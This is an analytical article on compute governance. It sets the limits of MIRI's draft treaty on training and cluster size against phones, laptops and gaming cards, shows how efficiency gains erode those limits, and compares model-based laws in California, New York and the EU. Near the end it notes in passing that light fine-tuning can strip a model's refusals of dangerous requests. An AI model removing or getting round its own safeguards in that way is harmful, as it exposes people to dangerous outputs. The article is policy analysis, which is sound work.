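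Data-centre AI chips in 2026 support much of this. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) estimates that Amazon had probably installed 2 to 3 million of its Trainium2 chips by the end of 2025. That is at least 25 times the number needed for a twofold speed-up. Google's supplier Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, in the third quarter of 2026. TPUs made Google the largest owner of AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI.

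Cost is another reason to design such a chip. Trainium2 has about two-thirds of the H100's rated speed, but You and colleagues cite an estimate that it costs Amazon about $4,000, whereas an H100 sells for more than $20,000. Much of that difference is Nvidia's profit. Amazon would have a reason to make its own chips even if CPUs were improving quickly, because it would otherwise be buying Nvidia GPUs, not CPUs.

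Nvidia still supplied more than 60 percent of AI computing power in Epoch AI's count. Its GPUs can run many kinds of parallel program, but they have become more specialised. Nvidia removed most of the 64-bit circuits from the B300, which left scientists in much the position that Thompson and Spanuth had predicted. Thompson and Spanuth also predicted that some users would redesign their calculations to suit chips made for others, as scientists now do with the Ozaki scheme.

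Their account of CPUs has held up less well. Demand from AI agents now funds better general-purpose processors, such as Nvidia's Vera. It is too early to tell whether ordinary programs will get faster more quickly as a result. If the demand lasts, though, the predicted shortage of money will not be what holds CPUs back.

Phone and PC makers have added specialised circuits, as Thompson and Spanuth expected, but have put them on the same chip as the CPU, so buyers don't have to choose between the two. These circuits let the devices run AI, but they haven't narrowed the gap with data centres, whose chips have gained memory while some phones now come with less.

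## Limits drafted to leave household computers alone

Phones and laptops can't yet train a large model, so a government could in principle stop large training runs without restricting those devices. MIRI, the nonprofit that wants to halt frontier AI development, tried to do this in a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, published in November 2025. According to MIRI's *Summary* of May 2026, the treaty's thresholds should prevent anyone from training a superintelligence "while excluding most household and personal use". A superintelligence here is an AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The United States and China would lead the coalition, and the halt could last for decades.

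### Three limits on training and one on chips

The draft sets four main numbers, all of which a technical body could later change:

| Limit | Amount | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| Monitored threshold | 10²² FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must approve the training run in advance |
| Post-training limit | 10²³ FLOP | Nobody may give a finished model this much further training |
| Strict threshold | 10²⁴ FLOP | Nobody may carry out the training run |
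| Cluster limit | 16 H100-equivalents (TPP 253,440) | The owner must keep the chips in a declared, monitored facility |

These limits are low by AI industry standards. Training Llama 3 70B took about six times the strict threshold. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* estimates that a run of 10²⁴ FLOP costs around a million dollars.

The monitored threshold would affect the training of models that run on phones. Training a 3-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens takes 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP (6 × 3 billion × 10 trillion). A phone maker could still train one, but only with the inspectors' approval and with methods from an approved list.

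Hobbyist training falls much further below the limits. Fine-tuning a small model on 10 million tokens, the 24-minute job on Microsoft's RTX Spark box, takes about 55,000 times less computation than the monitored threshold of 10²² FLOP. An RTX 4090 running at 40 percent of its training speed would need almost five years to reach that threshold.

A limit on FLOP is hard to enforce by itself, because inspectors can't count the operations of a computer they don't know about. The cluster limit is meant to make large secret runs too slow. Sixteen H100s using 40 percent of their 16-bit speed perform about 6.3 × 10¹⁵ operations per second (16 × 990 trillion × 0.4), or about 2 × 10²³ in a year, so they would take five years to reach the strict threshold. MIRI assumes 8-bit training at 50 percent of full speed, which shortens the time to two years.

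The cluster limit does much less to enforce the other two thresholds. On MIRI's assumptions, 16 H100s reach the monitored threshold in about a week and the post-training limit in 73 days. Somebody with a legal, unmonitored cluster could therefore break the ban on heavy post-training within a few months. MIRI accepts some of this risk because it thinks training at such a small scale is probably harmless with current methods.

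### Cluster size, not chip type, protects a phone

An iPhone contains an AI chip by MIRI's broad definition, which covers NPUs and even repurposed hardware. The draft nevertheless leaves the phone alone because the cluster limit depends on the combined speed of a group of chips. This is how the limit applies to the devices in earlier sections:

| Device | TPP | Share of the limit | Number needed to reach it |
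|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone with an A18 Pro (NPU only) | 280 | 0.1% | 906 |
| Laptop with a 40-TOPS NPU (NPU only) | 320 | 0.1% | 792 |
| Surface RTX Spark Dev Box | 2,000 | 0.8% | 127 |
| RTX 4090 gaming card | 5,285 | 2% | 48 |
| DGX Station for Windows | About 60,000 | 24% | 5 |
| Horizon supercomputer (GPUs only) | About 160 million | About 63,000% | 1 |

No household would reach the limit by accident. Even a family with four gaming PCs, four laptops and four phones would reach less than a tenth of it. A small company could own four DGX Stations without having to declare them.

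The limit is cheaper to reach with RTX 4090s than with H100s. MIRI estimates that 16 H100s cost about $500,000, which few individuals would spend. Forty-seven RTX 4090s, which stay just below the limit, would cost about $75,000 at the launch price of $1,599 each, not including the computers to run them.

The draft treats chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they work together on one job. The last condition would cover the machines of the scattered volunteers who trained Pluralis-8B, since together they equalled about 40 H100s. A gaming PC could thus be part of a covered cluster only while its owner was taking part in such a project.

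The condition about location causes more trouble. MIRI gives three H100 servers "in the same building" as an example of a covered cluster. On a literal reading, 800 employees with new laptops in one office building would also form one, as would a warehouse with a thousand iPhones. MIRI surely doesn't intend this, and it leaves the precise definition of an AI chip to an annex that nobody has written yet. The annex could exclude any chip with a TPP below, say, 1,000, which would exempt phones and ordinary laptops however many were in a building, while still counting gaming cards. The regulator would lose little, because phones and thin laptops are so bad at training a model together.

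Companies with their own servers would find it harder to stay under the limit. Thirty-eight of Intel's 128-core Xeons reach it with their matrix units on. At two processors per server, that is only 19 servers, which a database company could easily own. MIRI knows that some covered data centres will have nothing to do with AI, and it would let inspectors use different methods for them. Their owners would still have to declare them and accept monitoring.

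### Rules without a size limit

Other parts of the draft apply to AI chips of any size. A government would have to give 14 days' notice before any planned transfer of AI chips, even within one country. The technical body would track newly made AI chips until somebody installed them in a monitored cluster. Since NPUs count as AI chips, these rules as written cover every new phone.

In its commentary, MIRI proposes a much narrower rule, which would monitor sales of more than one H100-equivalent. It notes that factory inspectors can easily tell today's AI chips from smartphone chips by their high-bandwidth memory and specialised matrix circuits. Distinguishing chips this way would work for now, but it would bring back the test based on chip design that MIRI avoids in its cluster limit, and matrix circuits are already spreading into ordinary processors.

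The draft treaty leaves household computers alone only in member countries. Members could still trade non-AI chips freely with each other, but they would need authorisation to sell any "advanced computer chips" to countries outside the treaty, including chips that have nothing to do with AI. The draft counts a chip as advanced if its maker used a 28-nanometre process or anything newer, which covers the chips in practically every current phone and PC. MIRI wants the difference in treatment to give countries a reason to join.

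### How much faster is an H100 than a PC?

MIRI's descriptions of the gap between an H100 and a household computer vary widely. In an early public explanation of the treaty, MIRI said that AI chips do AI work at tens to thousands of times the speed of "consumer CPUs". A reader objected that gaming GPUs would be a better comparison, because their owners would reach the limits first.

A contributor to the draft partly agreed, but defended the comparison with ordinary computers because it shows how much the treaty would burden the public. The contributor wrote that a ban on the best gaming cards would be tolerable, whereas banning laptops would be "very costly / impossible". The contributor guessed that an H100 was 3 to 300 times as good as most laptops at AI tasks and probably less than ten times as good as a top gaming card, but knew of no published comparison covering many kinds of consumer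 hardware. MIRI later settled on a range of 3 to 10 times "most consumer PC hardware".

That range fits gaming PCs but not most PCs. By TPP, an H100 is two to three times as fast as a top gaming card, but about 50 times as fast as the NPU in a basic Copilot+ laptop and about 500 times as fast as a ten-core desktop CPU. The gap looks smaller when chatting with a small model, because that depends largely on memory speed, and an H100 reads its memory only about 26 times as fast as a thin laptop does.

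MIRI's lower figures therefore make its limit look tighter than it is. If most PCs were a tenth as fast as an H100, 160 of them would reach the limit, compared with 792 laptops in the table. The contributor's distinction between gaming cards and laptops matters if the limit has to fall, because the limit would cover gaming cards years before laptops.

### Training methods that need less computation

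A fixed cap on FLOP weakens over time because developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computation. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate how fast this happens. They first combined 1,324 test results, covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks, into one capability score per model. They then assumed this relationship:

**capability = k × ln(training FLOP) + b**

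Here k measures how much a model gains from more computation, and b measures the quality of the methods and data. To estimate k, Ho and colleagues compared Llama models of different sizes that Meta had trained the same way, and found an average of 0.168. Among the best models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Matching a year's improvement with the same methods and data would have taken e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6, times the computation, so the computation needed for a given capability fell to about a sixth each year.

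That figure is very uncertain. It depends on three generations of Llama models, which gave central estimates of 4, 5 and 20. Ho and colleagues report a full range of 1 to 50.

If training methods become six times more efficient each year, a permitted run of just under 10²⁴ FLOP would after one year match a run of 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP using the original methods, which is nearly as much compute as Meta used for Llama 3 70B. After three years, it would match a run of about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. After about two and a half years, the unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s, running for a year, could match a model that took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train at the start, about as much as GPT-4.

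### Lowering the cluster limit

The technical body could lower the cluster limit to compensate. MIRI mentions a cut from 16 to 8 H100-equivalents as a possible next step, and according to a note to *Article II* in an earlier version of the treaty, the book behind the proposal called 8 clearly safe. But if training becomes six times as efficient each year, halving the limit makes up for less than five months of progress.

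To keep an unmonitored cluster from becoming more useful, the technical body would have to divide the limit by six every year. The limit would fall from 16 H100-equivalents to 2.7 after one year, 0.44 after two and 0.07 after three. The DGX Station would exceed it in the first year. The RTX 5090 would be just under it after two years and well over it after three. In the fourth year, the limit would be low enough to cover ordinary laptops and phones.

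The result depends heavily on the rate of progress. The table uses four central estimates and assumes that the devices themselves get no faster:

| Yearly fall in the computation needed | Source of the estimate | Limit after two years (H100-equivalents) | One RTX 5090 exceeds it after | One 40-TOPS laptop exceeds it after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | MIRI's draft | 1.8 | 3.3 years | 6.1 years |
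| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues | 0.44 | 2.0 years | 3.7 years |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI | 0.16 | 1.6 years | 2.9 years |
| 20-fold | MIRI's later post | 0.04 | 1.2 years | 2.2 years |

The draft's figure comes from a 2024 study, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists other estimates of three- to fourfold. The tenfold figure is a best guess from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50. The highest figure, from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, is a forecast for a single year, with an interval of 2 to 200. The table is not a reliable timetable, but even at the slowest rate, the limits can leave gaming cards alone for only a few years.

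Small clusters may gain less than the table implies. Epoch AI reports an experiment in which a modern type of network needed 6.3 times less computation than an older type in a very small training run, but 26 times less in a run 30 times as large. If many improvements work like this, somebody with 16 H100s or one gaming card wouldn't get their full benefit.

Better training data also explains much of the progress, and some of that data comes from larger models. In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 percent of the larger model's abilities with 3 percent of its training computation. A ban on large training runs would stop developers from making better large models to imitate, but the existing ones would remain available.

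Faster hardware has the opposite effect. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an estimate that the computation a dollar buys grows about 1.3-fold a year. Combined with sixfold annual gains in training efficiency, this would cut the cost of reaching a given capability nearly eightfold a year.

Enforcement would probably fail before the limit was low enough to cover laptops. MIRI thinks intelligence services can find data centres with about 10,000 H100s, is unsure about 1,000, and expects clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. It also says inspectors probably couldn't reliably monitor clusters of 16. Under a limit of 0.44 H100s, inspectors would have to find every pair of RTX 4090s.

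### Restricting research so that the limit can stay

MIRI agrees that lowering the limit forever isn't a solution. It warns in its draft that without restrictions on research, "widespread consumer computers would eventually become dangerous". MIRI doubts that anyone could monitor those computers and thinks it would be wrong to try. It therefore wants to slow research progress so that the cluster limit can stay well above the power of any home computer.

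The draft would restrict research on better ways to train general-purpose models, on training across scattered machines, and on faster or more efficient AI chips and how to make them. The technical body would ban some of this work and supervise the rest. Inspectors could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. MIRI estimates that the leading AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff in total, which makes monitoring this research more practical than monitoring hundreds of millions of PCs.

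It also discusses the risk of sudden advances. The study behind its threefold figure found that the transformer, the type of network used in today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven on its own. Steady progress would give governments time to notice that the limit was failing, but a jump of that size might not. An entirely different approach to AI might hardly need AI chips.

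The rules on chip research would affect ordinary computing more than the cluster limit would. An NPU is an AI chip by MIRI's definition, and factories use some of the same processes to make phone processors and data-centre chips. A strict regulator could therefore block the next generation of phone NPUs and gaming cards. MIRI would restrict only research that brings superintelligence closer or makes violations harder to detect, so a lenient regulator could allow these products. But MIRI also suggests that the restrictions might have to cover research on consumer hardware that trains models efficiently.

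It would be hard to leave consumer chips out for long. Suppose the halt lasts 30 years and a laptop should still be under the adjusted limit at the end. The laptop starts at 1/792 of the limit, so its speed and the efficiency of training methods can together improve by at most 25 percent a year. If PC speeds doubled every three years, they would use that up even without better training methods. Keeping an RTX 5090 or its successors under the limit for as long would leave room for only 13 percent a year. The draft could keep household computers legal for decades, but it would probably have to stop them from getting much faster at AI.

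### What critics object to

One critic thinks the cluster limit is too strict. The critic calculates that 16 H100s would need about 2,000 years to repeat the largest training runs of 2025, which hadn't caused a catastrophe, and that 64 H100s would be safe enough for a 50-year halt if methods improved tenfold in total. The tenfold assumption is weak because methods would improve that much in about 15 months at the rate Ho and colleagues estimate. The higher limit therefore makes sense only if the restrictions on research work very well.

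Another commenter suspects that the thresholds could be far too high. If 10²⁰ FLOP were enough to build a superintelligence, a single H100 running at full speed could do it in little more than a day, and an RTX 4090 in about a week. No government could enforce a limit low enough to prevent that. MIRI concedes that nobody knows how much computation a superintelligence would take, and treats this as a reason to choose low thresholds, comparing the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance. This argument supports stopping early, but it doesn't show that limiting clusters would be enough.

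Another critic objected to the research restrictions themselves, arguing that they would slow work on making AI safe because safety researchers learn a lot from experiments on capable models. The critic also reported that agreements of this kind often broke down in simulated negotiations. A contributor to the draft has acknowledged that the team doesn't yet have good answers about what exactly the research rules should cover. This is a serious gap because those rules determine how long the cluster limit can leave household computers alone.

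### Laws that look at the developer or the model

California, New York and the European Union have chosen triggers that don't depend on a device at all:

| Law | Model it covers | Who has the strictest duties |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A general-purpose "foundation model" trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations, including later fine-tuning by the developer | Developers of such models with revenue above $500 million in the previous year |
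| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | The same threshold of 10²⁶ operations | Developers with revenue above $500 million |
| EU AI Act | A general-purpose model with "high-impact capabilities", which the law presumes above 10²⁵ FLOP of total training | The model's provider, whatever its revenue |

The European Commission can also classify a model below 10²⁵ FLOP as posing systemic risk, for example because of its abilities or its number of users. The provider of a model above the threshold can argue that the model is an exception.

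These laws require much less than MIRI asks for. They mostly make developers assess risks, publish or document their safety measures and report serious incidents. None of them bans training above a certain size. MIRI's strict threshold is a tenth of the European threshold and a hundredth of the American ones.

The limits hardly affect household devices, because a company's duties depend on what it trained and, in the American laws, on how much it earned. A person who buys a faster phone or a second gaming card takes on no new obligations. Nobody could cross the thresholds at home by mistake either, because an RTX 4090 running at 40 percent of its training speed would need about 4,800 years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP.

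Such triggers are also easy to apply, because a developer can calculate the FLOP before training starts. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes them as imperfect but among the best options for identifying models that deserve closer scrutiny. In the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), participants generally wanted several types of threshold, each with its own purpose, but disagreed about what role training computation should play.

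Efficiency gains weaken these triggers too. If the computation needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, a capability that first took 10²⁶ FLOP takes less than 10²⁵ after about 16 months, and a developer could then match it without reaching any of the three thresholds. Lowering a model threshold is much easier than lowering a cluster limit, though, because it brings more developers under the rule, not more device owners. An RTX 4090 would still need about 480 years to reach a threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP.

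Distillation is another way around the triggers. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 addressed this by also covering models distilled from a frontier model if the computation cost more than $5 million. Such a rule can cover a model small enough to run on a PC, but it applies to the company that made the model, not to the PC's owner.

### After the weights are public

All three laws lose most of their effect once a developer releases a model's weights. The developer keeps its duties, but anyone can copy the model, and a person who only runs a copy isn't a frontier developer. A person who modifies it usually isn't either. To meet California's definition, that person must have used, or intend to use, more than 10²⁶ operations. Under the European Commission's guidelines, somebody who modifies a model counts as a new provider if the change takes more than a third of the original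 training computation. For a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, that is 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about 18 million times the computation in the 24-minute fine-tuning job.

A small amount of fine-tuning can stop a model from refusing dangerous requests. A regulator could order the developer to withdraw the model, and websites might delete it, but people who had already downloaded it could keep running it offline. To stop them, a government would have to inspect private computers or control what software they can run.

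MIRI's treaty has the same difficulty with existing models. The draft lets people keep using models from before the agreement because MIRI considers it infeasible to stop them, and it bans only large amounts of further training. MIRI wants the halt to begin before anyone trains a model that is dangerous merely to run. Once such a model exists, governments would also have to control inference, and if the model were public and fit on a gaming card or a PC, the rule would have to cover household computers again.
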